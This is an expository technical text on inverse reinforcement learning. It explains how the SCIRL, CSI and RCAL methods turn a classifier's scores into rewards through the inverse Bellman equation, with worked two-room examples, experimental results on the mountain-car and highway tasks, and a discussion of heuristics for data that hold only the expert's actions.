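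Some methods construct the features automatically. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes one called FIRL, which starts from simple yes-or-no properties of a state and combines them through a regression tree until the reward is consistent with the demonstrations. Piot and colleagues dispensed with feature expectations altogether. Their classifier learns a score function $q$ as a sum of decision trees, so the trees take the place of handpicked features. To bring in the dynamics, they added a penalty to the large-margin loss: the average of

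$$\big|\, q(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} q(s',a') \,\big|$$

over recorded transitions. If $q$ is an optimal action-value function and the transitions are deterministic, the quantity inside the bars is the reward for that step. The penalty thus favours scores for which most rewards are close to zero. It also ties the scores in one state to those in the next, which a plain classifier leaves independent. The method returns a policy, and because the new objective is not convex, training may end in a local minimum.

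### Nonlinear rewards and learned features

SCIRL's main idea does not require a linear reward. For a fixed policy, an action-value is the sum of the rewards of all states, each weighted by the discounted expected number of visits to that state. These visit counts do not depend on the reward, so one could compute them once and then fit a reward of any form, such as a neural network, without solving a control problem. However, the objective would generally no longer be convex, and a table of visit counts for all pairs of states becomes very large in problems with many states.

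Econometrics had a method with this structure long before SCIRL. Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller published the conditional choice probability method in 1993, and Sanghvi and colleagues explain how it fits into inverse reinforcement learning. The method assumes that the expert chooses partly at random. It estimates the expert's policy from the demonstrations, keeps this estimate fixed, and adjusts the reward parameters until the softmax of the action-values reproduces the expert's choices. The softmax makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its value. With a linear reward, the method amounts to SCIRL with a softmax classifier instead of the margin classifier, except that the action-values include an extra term for the randomness of future choices.

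Economists also developed a method that does not need the transition probabilities. Adusumilli and Eckardt (2019), in *Temporal-Difference estimation of dynamic discrete choice models*, estimate the terms of the value function by temporal differences, much as SCIRL can estimate feature expectations. Their estimator handles continuous states and only requires solving a small linear equation.

Most successors in machine learning keep the product of weights and feature expectations but learn the features with neural networks. *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features* (2019) combines such a network with an initial policy obtained by imitation, and recovers rewards from a fixed batch of data. *PsiPhi-Learning* (Filos, Lyle and colleagues, 2021) uses demonstrations by several agents with different goals in the same environment. The agents share the reward features $\phi$,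 but each has its own weights and feature expectations.

Their training alternates between two losses. A softmax classification loss adjusts each agent's weights and feature expectations to predict that agent's actions. A temporal-difference loss then adjusts both the features and the feature expectations so that the expectations at one step equal the current features plus the discounted expectations at the next. SCIRL instead starts from features fixed by the user, derives the feature expectations from them, and learns only the weights by classification.

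Learning the features removes the need to choose them, but it also leaves the per-state offsets undetermined. In SCIRL, the fixed features determine these offsets, up to whatever freedom the weights leave. When the feature expectations are free, the classification loss again permits any offset, and the learned features absorb it. Accordingly, Filos and colleagues prove that their method recovers features that explain the behaviour only up to potential-based shaping, which adds a function of the state to the reward and subtracts the function's discounted expected value at the next state. They note that the weights are unnecessary with a single demonstrator. In that case, the method fits action-values whose softmax matches the expert's policy and finds a reward that explains them.

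Experience with other tasks can supply some of the missing information. *Basis for Intentions* (2022) first trains an agent by ordinary reinforcement learning on several tasks with known rewards to learn features and successor features. It then fits these to an expert with losses like those of Filos and colleagues, starting the weights at their average over the earlier tasks. If the pre-trained successor features already suit the expert, training changes mainly the weights, which is close to what SCIRL does. If the expert's task differs greatly from the earlier ones, the features have to change too, so the data from one expert must determine much more than the weights.

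If learned features stay fixed after training, the method is still limited to rewards that are linear in them. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) describes agents that learn state features from recorded data and then prepare a policy for every possible weight vector. These policies are guaranteed to be optimal only for rewards in the linear span of the features. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works without known reward features. It extends a method that first fits a softmax classifier to the expert's choices and then converts the classifier's log-probabilities into a reward. Its test tasks, which include a highway simulator, have rewards built from four features that the learner is not given.

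## Classification followed by regression of a reward

CSI trains a classifier on state-action pairs, as in plain imitation, and only then uses the dynamics to turn the classifier's scores into a reward. SCIRL instead builds the dynamics into the classifier's features before training. The group developed the two methods in parallel.

### The inverse Bellman equation

For a reward $R$, the optimal action-value function $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected discounted reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. An agent that acts optimally takes the best action in the next state, so $Q^*$ satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

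$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a) \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a').$$

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the user knows $R$ and wants $Q^*$. This is hard because $Q^*$ appears on both sides, once inside a maximum. The reward appears only once, so anyone who knows $Q^*$ can find $R$ by subtraction. CSI performs this subtraction with the classifier's score function $q$ in place of $Q^*$:

$$R_C(s,a) = q(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a) \max_{a'} q(s',a').$$

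This is the inverse Bellman equation, and Klein calls $R_C$ the reward of the classifier.

Whatever numbers $q$ contains, they are the optimal action-values for $R_C$. The proof takes two lines:

1. Moving the sum to the other side gives $q(s,a) = R_C(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a) \max_{a'} q(s',a')$, so $q$ solves the optimality equation for the reward $R_C$.
2. The equation has only one solution: if the largest difference between two solutions were $d$, their right-hand sides would differ by at most $\gamma d$, so $d \le \gamma d$, and since $\gamma < 1$ this means $d = 0$.

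The classifier picks the action with the highest score, so its decision rule is an optimal policy for $R_C$. If it picks the expert's action in every state, the expert's policy is optimal for $R_C$ too, and $R_C$ solves the inverse problem.

The proof removes the earlier doubt about reading scores as action-values, but the result is rather weak because the proof works for any $q$. Even a table of random numbers is the optimal action-value function of some reward. It remains open whether anybody would want the reward that corresponds to the scores.

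### One noisy target for each transition

The formula for $R_C$ contains the transition probabilities, which the user often does not know. A recorded transition from $s_i$ to $s'_i$ under action $a_i$ provides a substitute for the sum:

$$\hat r_i = q(s_i,a_i) - \gamma \max_{a'} q(s'_i,a').$$

Suppose an action has a score of 0.5 and leads with equal probability to one of two states, whose highest scores are 1 and 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, a transition to the first state gives a target of −0.4 and a transition to the second gives 0.5. Neither target is close to the true $R_C$ of 0.05, but their average equals it.

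Averaging noisy numbers is what regression does. A regression algorithm learns to predict a number from an input, and if it minimises the squared error, its best prediction is the mean of the targets for that input. CSI therefore consists of these steps:

1. Train a score-based classifier on the expert's pairs $(s_i,a_i)$ to obtain $q$.
2. Compute $\hat r_i$ for every transition in a second set of data.
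3. Train a regressor with the pairs $(s_i,a_i)$ from the second set as inputs and the numbers $\hat r_i$ as targets. The function it learns is the reward.

One regression is enough because $q$ no longer changes. Reinforcement learning algorithms such as fitted Q-iteration also regress on targets computed from transitions, but their targets contain the function they are learning, so they have to recompute the targets and repeat the regression many times.

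The second set of data can come from a source other than the expert, such as random exploration, and does not need to be labeled with rewards or correct actions. It should include actions that the expert would not choose. When the user has only the expert's transitions, CSI assigns low substitute targets to the other actions.

SCIRL needed a linear reward so that the weights could be taken out of the discounted sum. CSI doesn't compute that sum, so its regressor can be any method that predicts numbers, such as a neural network or a forest of decision trees, and the reward can take any form the regressor can represent. The classifier can be any that computes scores, whereas SCIRL requires scores that are linear in the feature expectations. Klein considered this freedom the main strength of CSI. A user can run two standard programs with their default settings, or adapt either step to a difficult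 problem. It also makes the method easier to check, since one can test the classifier on expert decisions and the regressor on transitions that were left out of training. The expert is nearly optimal for the learned reward if both steps have small errors, by a bound due mainly to Bilal Piot.

Klein calls the classification step short-sighted because it has to generalise from one state to another without information about where actions lead, which is used only in the regression step. If the classifier generalises badly, even an accurate regression will produce a reward for the wrong behaviour.

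### The rewards behind the two score tables

Tables A and B classify equally well but lead to different rewards. Table A is the margin classifier's solution for the two rooms, and table B contains the expert's action-values for a reward defined on rooms.

In table A, switching out of room 1 has a score of 0.5 and leads to room 2, where the highest score is also 0.5. With the discount factor of 0.5, the reward for switching is $0.5 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. Staying in room 1 has a score of −0.5, and the highest score in room 1 is 0.5, so the reward for staying is $-0.5 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = -0.75$. In table B, the reward is $0 - 0.5 \times 2 = -1$ for switching and $-1 - 0.5 \times 0 = -1$ for staying.

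| Room and action | Next room | Reward from table A | Reward from table B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, switch (expert) | 2 | 0.25 | −1 |
| 1, stay | 1 | −0.75 | −1 |
| 2, stay (expert) | 2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2, switch | 1 | −0.75 | 1 |

The reward from table B is −1 in room 1 and +1 in room 2, whatever action the agent takes. The reward from table A depends only on whether the agent's action matches the expert's label, and is 0.25 for a match and −0.75 otherwise.

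Both rewards make the expert optimal, but the one from table A does not depend on the transitions. The highest score is 0.5 in both rooms, so the subtraction removes 0.25 wherever the action leads. The same labels would give the same reward if "switch" kept the agent in place and "stay" moved it. In a building with these swapped effects, an agent trained on the reward from table B would learn to use "switch" to remain in room 2, but one trained on the reward from table A would still choose "switch" in room 1 and so stay there.

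Giving the regressor only the room as input, so that it has to find a reward on rooms, does not solve the problem for table A. If the data contain both actions equally often, the targets in each room are 0.25 and −0.75 in equal numbers, so the regression returns their mean, −0.25, for both rooms. Every policy is optimal for a constant reward, so a perfect classifier followed by the best possible regression has produced one of the trivial answers. The failure is visible in the training error, because every prediction misses its target by 0.5.

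Unequal sampling makes the reward worse in a less obvious way, because it then reflects how somebody collected the data rather than where the expert wanted to go. If the expert's action makes up three quarters of the data in room 2 and half in room 1, the regression returns 0 for room 2 and −0.25 for room 1. This preference for room 2 happens to be right, but exchanging the proportions would reverse it.

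With table B, the same regression returns −1 and +1 without error. The information about which room is better must already be in the per-state offsets. The rewards from the two tables differ by potential-based shaping, so they lead to the same behaviour as long as the dynamics stay the same.

### What the reward can add to the classifier

The proof that $q$ is optimal for $R_C$ also has an awkward consequence for imitation. If the regression is perfect, solving the control problem for $R_C$ only recovers the classifier's decision rule, which the user already had after the first step. Where the classifier prefers a wrong action, the agent will prefer it too, and where all scores tie, the agent may take any action.

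So if CSI imitates better than its classifier, it must be because the learned reward differs from $R_C$. The difference can be computed for the highway simulator, because Klein used an indicator feature for every state-action pair. With five actions and a small penalty on the weights, the margin classifier scores the expert's action at 0.8 and each other action at −0.2 in a demonstrated state. In all other states, every score is 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expert's move from one demonstrated state to another has a regression target of $0.8 - 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.08$.

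A move from an unfamiliar state into a demonstrated one has an exact reward of $0 - 0.9 \times 0.8 = -0.72$. This cancels the discounted value of arriving there, so an agent optimising $R_C$ has no reason to make the move. But a regression on the expert's transitions has no data about unfamiliar states, and with indicator features, the minimum-norm least-squares solution gives them a reward of 0. Without the −0.72, the agent gains by returning to the demonstrated states, where the expert's actions earn a positive reward.

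In this case, the improvement over the classifier would come from missing data. If the second dataset covered every state and action, the regression would also learn the −0.72 and the advantage would disappear. A regressor that treats similar states alike can also depart from $R_C$, which may help or hurt, because the smoothing depends on the regressor and not on the expert's behavior.

*Using entropy-regularized imitation learning to bridge behavioural cloning and inverse reinforcement learning*, a later paper, uses the order of these steps more deliberately. It first fits a policy to the demonstrations, with a penalty for departing from a prior policy. It then inverts a Bellman-style update to get a shaped reward and matching action-values, which it uses to improve the cloned policy with additional data.

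### The mountain-car and highway experiments

Klein tested CSI on the two problems he had used for SCIRL, with the same demonstrations and final control step. CSI received only the expert's transitions, so both methods relied on their substitutes for missing data. Klein compared CSI with SCIRL and the relative-entropy method, leaving out the plain classifiers, which had done worse. He repeated each experiment 100 times.

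On mountain car, the classifier was the support vector machine from the SCIRL experiment. The regressor was a support vector regression, the equivalent method for predicting numbers, with the default settings of a standard software library. Klein chose these two methods to minimize the user's work. The expert supplied 10, 30, 100 or 300 transitions, and sets of 10 or 30 typically did not include a complete drive to the goal.

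On the highway, the first step was the margin classifier and the second was ordinary least squares, both with the indicator features.

Like SCIRL, CSI needed clearly fewer steps than the relative-entropy method to reach the goal on mountain car. The CSI and SCIRL curves were too close to rank by eye, so Klein tested whether their average results differed. He used Student's test when the two methods' variances appeared equal and Welch's test when they did not. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two methods were equally good on average.

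| Problem | Expert transitions | p-value for CSI against SCIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 10 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹² |
| Mountain car | 30 | 0.38 |
| Mountain car | 100 | 0.013 |
| Mountain car | 300 | 0.74 |
| Highway | 9 | 0.30 |
| Highway | 49 | 0.0089 |
| Highway | 100 | 0.0018 |
| Highway | 225 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Highway | 400 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵⁰ |

Klein counted a difference as real if the p-value was below 0.01. By that standard, CSI did better on mountain car only with the smallest data set. With more data, both methods came very close to the expert. On the highway, CSI did better with 49 or more transitions.

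The last p-value is very small, but it measures the certainty of the difference, not its size. From about 50 transitions on, all three methods reached average values between roughly 6 and 7.6, on a chart running from −2 to 8. Klein himself called CSI's results only slightly better than SCIRL's.

Some of that difference may also be due to SCIRL's crude estimates of the feature expectations, which CSI does not need. Klein had avoided the more careful least-squares estimate because it required a matrix inversion that was slow to repeat 100 times. The experiments therefore show that the simple version of CSI did at least as well as that of SCIRL on two toy problems. They don't test the general version of CSI, in which the second set of data contains other actions and the regression can approach the true $R_C$. By the argument above, the final policy should move closer to the classifier's in that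 version.

Klein also began two more ambitious applications, an emulator for Atari 2600 video games and a robot arm controlled through a brain-computer interface. He could not finish either, although finding the reward was the easy part of both. For the arm, an algorithm was to learn from a demonstrator how to translate filtered brain signals into commands. SCIRL produced a reward for this task at a summer workshop in 2012, but the team ran out of time to collect the data needed to optimise the reward, so nobody could judge its quality.

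### Penalizing the reward during classification

One way to avoid the final control problem is to let the dynamics influence the classifier's scores directly and then use its decisions. Klein mentioned a plan to merge a support vector machine and a support vector regression into a single optimisation problem that would yield a policy. In 2014, Piot and colleagues published a boosted classifier that also combines the two steps, which they call reward-regularized classification for apprenticeship learning (RCAL).

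CSI computes the targets $\hat r_j$ after training and fits a reward to them. RCAL computes them during training and penalizes their size. With $N_E$ expert pairs and $N_P$ recorded transitions, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{N_E}\sum_{i=1}^{N_E}\Big(\max_a\big[q(s_i,a)+L(s_i,a)\big]-q(s_i,a_i)\Big)+\frac{\lambda}{N_P}\sum_{j=1}^{N_P}\Big|\,q(s_j,a_j)-\gamma\max_{a'}q(s'_j,a')\Big|.$$

The first part is the margin loss, and the quantity inside the bars is $\hat r_j$. Penalizing absolute values tends to make many terms exactly zero, while penalizing squares would shrink all of them a little.

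The preference for sparse rewards comes from Piot, Geist and Pietquin's comparison in *Learning from Demonstrations*, where classifiers had trouble with such rewards. They reasoned that a classifier most needs information about the dynamics when the expert is working towards a distant goal, and that a sparse reward is also a sensible assumption in that case.

If transitions are random, the penalty is stricter than a penalty on the reward itself. In the earlier example with targets of −0.4 and 0.5, the average size of the targets is 0.45, although the reward is only 0.05. Piot and colleagues point out that, with enough data, the penalty is never smaller than the average size of the reward, so scores with a small penalty have a small reward. But a score function with a perfectly sparse reward can still incur a large penalty if chance decides whether the next state is good or bad.

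The penalty has an interesting effect in the two rooms. Suppose the data contain each of the four transitions once, and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the value that Piot and colleagues used. The average size of the rewards is 0.5 for table A and 1 for table B, so RCAL prefers A to B. But it can do better than either:

| Room and action | Score that minimises the RCAL criterion | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|
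| 1, switch (expert) | 2/3 | 0 |
| 1, stay | −1/3 | −2/3 |
| 2, stay (expert) | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| 2, switch | 1/3 | 0 |

The expert's action still leads by 1 in both rooms, so the margin loss is zero. The average size of the rewards has fallen to ⅓. Two of the four rewards are zero, and the other two are a penalty for staying in room 1 and a positive reward for staying in room 2.

Unlike the scores in table A, these scores are higher in room 2 than in room 1. The difference comes from the penalty, which compares each score with the best score in the room the action leads to. If the two actions swapped effects, room 1 would have the higher scores. RCAL therefore recovers some of the information in the per-state offsets, but by assuming that the reward is sparse rather than by knowing its features.

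The expert's two transitions alone do not contain this information. Scores of 0 for the expert's actions and −1 for the others then make both the margin loss and the penalty zero, and the two rooms look alike again.

### Boosted trees and their results

Piot and colleagues minimise the criterion by boosting, which builds a function as a sum of many simple ones. The scores start at zero. In each round, the algorithm trains a small classification tree that assigns +1 or −1 to each state-action pair, then subtracts a multiple of the tree's output from the scores. The multiple shrinks each round.

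Each tree is trained on examples of scores that should rise or fall. For every demonstrated state, the score of the expert's action should rise, and the score of the highest-scoring alternative, with the margin included, should fall. Every recorded transition adds two more examples. If its implied reward is positive, the score of the action taken should fall and the best score in the next state should rise. If the reward is negative, both should move the other way. These examples carry less weight than the expert's, in proportion to $\lambda$. Because a tree outputs the same value for whole groups of states, a correction in one state also applies to others in its group.

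They first tested RCAL on Klein's highway simulator, with 30 trees, a discount factor of 0.99 and five expert trajectories of varying length. They measured the share of the expert's value that the learned policy lost, averaged over all states and over 100 sets of demonstrations. They compared RCAL with SCIRL, with the relative-entropy method, and with the same boosted classifier without the penalty.

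When every algorithm received only the expert's transitions, RCAL did better than the boosted classifier. SCIRL and the relative-entropy method did badly, but this is weak evidence about the quality of their rewards, because the experimenters optimised those rewards with least-squares policy iteration, which learns a policy from recorded transitions and did not converge on such limited data. Both methods had produced good driving on this problem in Klein's experiments, which optimised the rewards using the simulator's known dynamics.

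The experimenters then added 100 random trajectories of ten steps each. Policy iteration now converged, and SCIRL, which used 3,645 features, performed about as well as RCAL, which used 30 trees, although RCAL reached its best level with shorter demonstrations. The boosted classifier performed much worse than both.

A second series of tests used Garnet problems, which are randomly generated decision processes. To make them resemble physical systems, Piot and colleagues arranged the states on a grid of two to five dimensions with up to ten values each, and let each action lead to a group of neighbouring states. A tenth of the states, chosen at random, had a reward of 1 and the rest had 0. They generated 100 problems and 100 expert trajectories for each.

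With expert-only data, RCAL did only slightly better than the boosted classifier. This fits the calculation for the two rooms, since the penalty has little effect when the data contain no other actions. When 100 random trajectories were added, RCAL clearly outperformed all the other methods, and its results varied little. Ten trees were enough for good performance.

These tests favour RCAL in one respect, because every Garnet reward was built to be sparse, as the penalty assumes. An expert whose reward changes with every step, such as a driver who pays for fuel by the metre, would be a harder case. The experiments also did not include CSI, so they do not show whether one combined step is better than two separate ones.

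For users who only want to imitate the expert, RCAL has a practical advantage over CSI because it returns a policy without requiring them to solve a final control problem. Users who want a reward can insert the scores into the inverse Bellman equation and fit a regression, as in CSI. But optimising that reward in the same environment would at best return the policy that RCAL had already provided.

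### Scores and rewards as two descriptions of one problem

Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Imitation Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the inverse Bellman equation to explain how the two fields relate in general. Imitation learning looks for a score function that ranks the expert's actions highest, while inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that makes those actions optimal. Piot et al. show that these problems are equivalent under suitable definitions. The inverse Bellman equation assigns exactly one reward to each score function, and each reward has exactly one optimal action-value function, so score functions and rewards correspond one to one.

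Several actions may be equally good in a state, and a policy that assigns only one action to each state cannot represent this, so the paper works with set-policies, which assign a set of actions to each state. A score function solves the imitation problem if its highest-scoring actions all belong to the expert's set, and a reward solves the inverse problem if its optimal actions all belong to that set. The equation turns every solution of one problem into a solution of the other.

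In the two rooms, a score table has four entries, and so does a reward on pairs of room and action. The tables that score "switch" strictly highest in room 1 and "stay" strictly highest in room 2 correspond one to one to the rewards for which the expert's policy is the only optimal one. A constant reward $c$ corresponds to a table with $2c$ in every entry. All actions tie in this table, so the constant reward is not a solution.

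This explains how classification can protect against trivial rewards. A classifier that strictly prefers the expert's actions cannot have a constant $R_C$. This protection covers only the exact reward. The regression on rooms alone started from table A, a good solution, but produced a constant reward because no reward on rooms corresponds to that table.

The correspondence also shows what the different methods have in common. CSI searches among score functions and converts the result to a reward at the end. RCAL also searches among score functions, but evaluates each by the size of its corresponding reward. SCIRL considers only score functions that come from a reward with the chosen features. Piot and colleagues present their framework as a way to derive existing algorithms of both kinds and to find imitation methods that account for the dynamics. In their experiments, algorithms from this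 family performed better and more robustly than standard imitation and inverse methods, including those designed to match the expert's trajectories.

The equivalence holds between the two sets of solutions and gives no reason to choose one solution over another. Every solution leads to the expert's behaviour in the original environment, so Tables A and B work equally well for imitation there. The choice matters when someone uses the reward in another environment, where one table leads the agent to the better room and the other makes it repeat the expert's commands.

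## Actions the expert never took

SCIRL and CSI both compare the expert's action with the other actions available in the same state, but expert-only data don't include those other actions. On the simulated highway, for example, SCIRL needs a feature expectation for each of the five actions in every demonstrated state, and a recording of the expert provides evidence about only one. CSI's regression step has the same gap. Expert-only data are still the easiest kind to collect, since trying out bad actions on a real machine can be slow or dangerous. In 2012, Klein and colleagues knew of no other inverse method that could work with expert-only data. Both methods do this by filling the gaps with invented values.

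### The delay assumption in SCIRL

Klein explained SCIRL's substitute by describing a driving-school car with two sets of controls. While an expert drives, a prankster in the passenger seat briefly tugs the wheel or touches a pedal. The expert corrects the disturbance at once and carries on, so the only effect is a moment's delay.

The substitute treats every action the expert did not choose in this way. For one time step, the agent is in an imaginary state whose features are all zero. From there, whatever it does, it moves on as if it had taken the expert's action in the original state. Everything the expert would have encountered arrives one step later, so its feature expectation shrinks by the discount factor:

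$$\hat\mu^E(s_i,a) = \gamma\,\hat\mu^E(s_i,a_i) \quad \text{for every } a \ne a_i.$$

The vector on the right still has to come from somewhere. In the simplest version, which Klein and colleagues used in their experiments, it is the discounted sum of the features along the rest of the recorded trajectory:

$$\hat\mu^E(s_i,a_i) = \sum_{j=i}^{N} \gamma^{\,j-i}\,\phi(s_j).$$

### The effect on the training objective

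Klein wrote that theory does not easily allow an analysis of this heuristic. But its effect on the margin loss takes only a substitution to work out. Let $v_i = \theta \cdot \hat\mu^E(s_i,a_i)$ be the expert's estimated value in state $s_i$. The expert's action scores $v_i$, and every other action scores $\gamma v_i$. With a margin of 1, the loss for this example is

$$\max(v_i,\; \gamma v_i + 1) - v_i = \max\big(0,\; 1 - (1-\gamma)\,v_i\big),$$

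and the whole objective becomes

$$J(\theta) = \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max\big(0,\; 1 - (1-\gamma)\,\theta \cdot \hat\mu^E(s_i,a_i)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

The loss no longer compares actions, since it depends on the path the expert followed but not on the action chosen or the alternatives. For an infinite path, $(1-\gamma)v_i$ is a weighted average of the rewards along it, with more weight on earlier steps. The loss is zero when this average is at least 1 starting from every visited state.

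A reward of 1 everywhere meets that condition for any set of endless paths, including those of an agent that acts at random. With the true feature expectations, every constant reward makes all the scores tie, so training the classifier discourages it. With the substitute, training still discourages the zero reward, which produces ties, but not a positive constant, which gives the expert's action the highest score in every state.

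The substitute also prevents SCIRL from learning penalties. Each update now either adds a multiple of the expert's own feature expectations to the weights or shrinks the weights towards zero. If the features are never negative, the weights start at zero and the steps are small, no weight becomes negative. In the earlier example of a driver who brakes behind a slow car, the substitute for the action of keeping the same speed contains the expert's collision-free future, delayed by one step, so the collision feature never enters the calculation.

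### A constant reward for the two rooms

In the two-room example, the expert's feature expectations are (1, 1) for switching out of room 1 and (0, 2) for staying in room 2. Suppose we know these two vectors exactly and use the substitute only for the other actions.

| Room and action | True feature expectation | Vector used | True value with $\theta = (1,1)$ | Score with $\theta = (1,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
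| 1, switch (expert) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| 1, stay | (1.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 1 |
| 2, stay (expert) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| 2, switch | (0.5, 1.5) | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 |

The loss is zero if $\tfrac12(\theta_1+\theta_2) \ge 1$ and $\theta_2 \ge 1$. The smallest weights that satisfy both conditions are (1, 1), so SCIRL returns a constant reward, for which every policy is optimal. With the true vectors, it returned (−1, 1). The training results don't show the problem, because the classifier picks the expert's action in both rooms with the full margin of 1. That margin is entirely estimation error, which SCIRL's performance bound requires to be small.

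The assumption about delay holds here, because an agent that stays in room 1 spends one more step there and then follows the expert's path. This gives (1, 0) plus half of (1, 1). The substitute omits the (1, 0), so it counts nothing for the extra step. When the reward is positive, this omission always makes the delay look like a loss.

Restoring the current state's features would give the correct (−1, 1) in this example, provided the penalty on the weights is small. But in room 2, the vector for a delay would then be (0, 1) plus half of (0, 2), which equals the expert's own vector, so no weights could produce a margin. For deterministic transitions, this version would require the expert's value to rise by a fixed amount at every step, which is impossible once the expert has settled somewhere.

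The constant reward is not inevitable, however. Suppose the demonstration has one step in room 1 and nine in room 2, and we keep the exact vectors for the expert's actions. The result then depends on the regularization:

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Reward in room 1 | Reward in room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 or less | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

With a stronger penalty, the optimal weights no longer satisfy both conditions in full. They are concentrated on room 2, where they reduce the loss most because the expert visits it more often and both paths end there.

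Raising the discount factor from 0.5 to 0.9 also changes the smallest weights that bring the loss to zero, to about 0.12 for room 1 and 1.10 for room 2. The constant reward still fits perfectly, but it no longer has the smallest weights. In all these cases, the preference for room 2 comes from the penalty on large weights and from the expert's visits, not from any evidence about what the other action would have done.

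Estimating the expert's vectors from a single recording changes the result again, because the recording ends. In the last recorded state, the estimate contains only that state's own features. With the original discount factor of 0.5, the loss reaches zero only if the reward there is 2. For the ten-step demonstration and a very small penalty, the result is almost exactly (0, 2), which is a good reward for this expert. But a recording that stopped after its first step would give (2, 0) and make the agent return to room 1.

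### Visited states as evidence of the goal

The reduced objective may explain why SCIRL still did well on the highway. With one indicator feature per state, the states the expert visited get positive weights and all others stay at zero. An agent that optimizes this reward therefore heads for the visited states. Because the features describe the speed and the positions of the cars, these are mostly states in which the agent is driving fast and safely.

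Each demonstration began in a random state, so the expert visited some states only by chance. The objective gives these states less weight. If the penalty is strong enough that every example still has a positive loss at the minimum, a state's weight there is proportional to the sum of $1-\gamma^j$ over the expert's visits to it, where $j$ is the step of the trajectory at which the visit occurs. With a discount factor of 0.9, a visit counts for 0.1 at the first step, 0.27 at the third, 0.65 at the tenth and 0.88 at the twentieth.

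At the other extreme, with almost no penalty, the weights depend mainly on where the recordings end. For one trajectory through distinct states, the last state gets a reward of 10 and every earlier one gets 1. This would suit the mountain-car problem, where the recording stops when the car reaches the goal. It may help explain why SCIRL did well there once the demonstrations included a complete drive, although the bell-shaped features in that experiment make the calculation less exact.

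Frequent visits are poor evidence of a goal when the expert has to pass through places it would rather avoid. A commuter may drive through an unpleasant tunnel twice a day because the only other route takes an hour longer. The substitute gives the tunnel a positive weight. Feature expectations for the other route would show how much time the tunnel saves, which could explain the choice without assuming that the commuter likes tunnels.

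Klein also noted that the substitute is probably a bad approximation when a single wrong action can take the system into a region with little or no way back, because the expert then cannot just resume the original path. For a robot at the top of a staircase, one wrong step leads to a long stay at the bottom, but the substitute represents it as a short pause. Klein advised users to watch for such cases when they set up a problem. He claimed that the heuristic worked on deterministic problems, although the highway simulator chooses the lane of each new car at random.

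### Invented targets in CSI

If all the transitions in CSI's regression step come from the expert, the regressor has no data about other actions, and nothing stops it from predicting a higher reward for them than for the expert's. Klein therefore added a target for every action the expert did not take in each demonstrated state. The target is the same for all of them:

$$\hat r_{\min} = \min_{1 \le i \le N} \hat r_i - 1 .$$

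The regressor then trains on the real and invented targets together. With five actions, 400 expert transitions produce 400 real targets and 1,600 invented ones. Klein justified the rule by pointing out that many inverse methods already assume the expert's choice is better than the alternatives by some margin.

Unlike SCIRL's substitute, this rule still uses the expert's action labels. In the two-room example, table A (the margin classifier's scores) gives a target of 0.25 for both of the expert's actions. The invented target for the other two actions is therefore −0.75, the same as real transitions would have given. CSI's invented targets match those from real transitions whenever the highest score is equal in all states and the expert's action leads by 1.

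When the highest scores differ between states, subtracting 1 may not be enough. Suppose the expert stays put in both rooms, and the classifier scores staying and switching at 0 and −1 in room 1, and at 10 and 9 in room 2. The expert's targets are 0 in room 1 and $10 - 0.5 \times 10 = 5$ in room 2, so the invented target for switching is −1. An agent that switches from room 1 gets a reward of −1, then 5 per step for staying in room 2. Switching is therefore worth $-1 + 0.5 \times 10 = 4$, while staying in room 1 is worth 0. The expert is not optimal for the learned reward, although the classifier made no mistakes and the regression fits every target. A real transition from room 1 to room 2 would have given a target of $-1 - 0.5 \times 10 = -6$, which removes the advantage of switching.

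Klein acknowledged that the theoretical guarantee for CSI does not cover the invented targets. Klein and colleagues claimed good results on expert-only data, but only "up to the use of some heuristics".

### Data that make the substitutes unnecessary

With a simulator, SCIRL can estimate the missing feature expectations by running rollouts in which the expert takes over after the first action. With $N$ demonstrated states, $|A|$ actions and $K$ repetitions for each pair, this takes $KN|A|$ rollouts. For 400 highway states and five actions, ten repetitions would require 20,000 rollouts. The expert would have to drive in all of them, which a program can do but a person probably can't.

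If the simulator is accurate, the estimates are correct on average, apart from a small error from cutting the rollouts short. With an inaccurate simulator, Klein noted, they are correct on average only for the simulated system. Rollouts on the real system avoid errors from the simulator, but they require a way to put the system into any chosen state and apply a bad action without breaking anything.

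Least-squares temporal differences can instead use transitions recorded in advance. Klein and colleagues suggested collecting them with a policy that usually follows the expert but sometimes takes a random action. Ideally, the transitions would start in states typical of the expert, and all actions would be equally frequent. SCIRL also needs the expert's action in the state where each transition ends, because the feature expectation is defined with the expert choosing every later action. If a random action leads to a state the expert never visits, someone has to ask the expert what to do there.

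CSI needs less from the expert because it uses the classifier's choice of action in the next state instead of asking the expert. Purely random exploration is enough, as long as it covers the states and actions that matter.

| Method | Data needed to avoid the substitute | Further help needed from the expert |
|---|---|---|
| SCIRL with rollouts | A simulator that can start in each demonstrated state | Control of the system after the first action |
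| SCIRL with temporal differences | Recorded transitions with varied actions | A choice of action in each state where a transition ends |
| CSI | Recorded transitions with varied actions | None |

Coverage is also a central difficulty in later theoretical work. *Offline Inverse RL*, which studies learning from a fixed set of recordings, notes that rewards learned under an earlier formulation of the problem are safe to optimize only if the data cover every state and action the agent can reach. It contrasts this demanding condition with the intuition that seeing the expert's actions should be enough to find at least one reward that makes the expert optimal. The reward that CSI derives from table A does make the expert optimal, wherever the actions lead, because it rewards the agent for copying the expert's labels.

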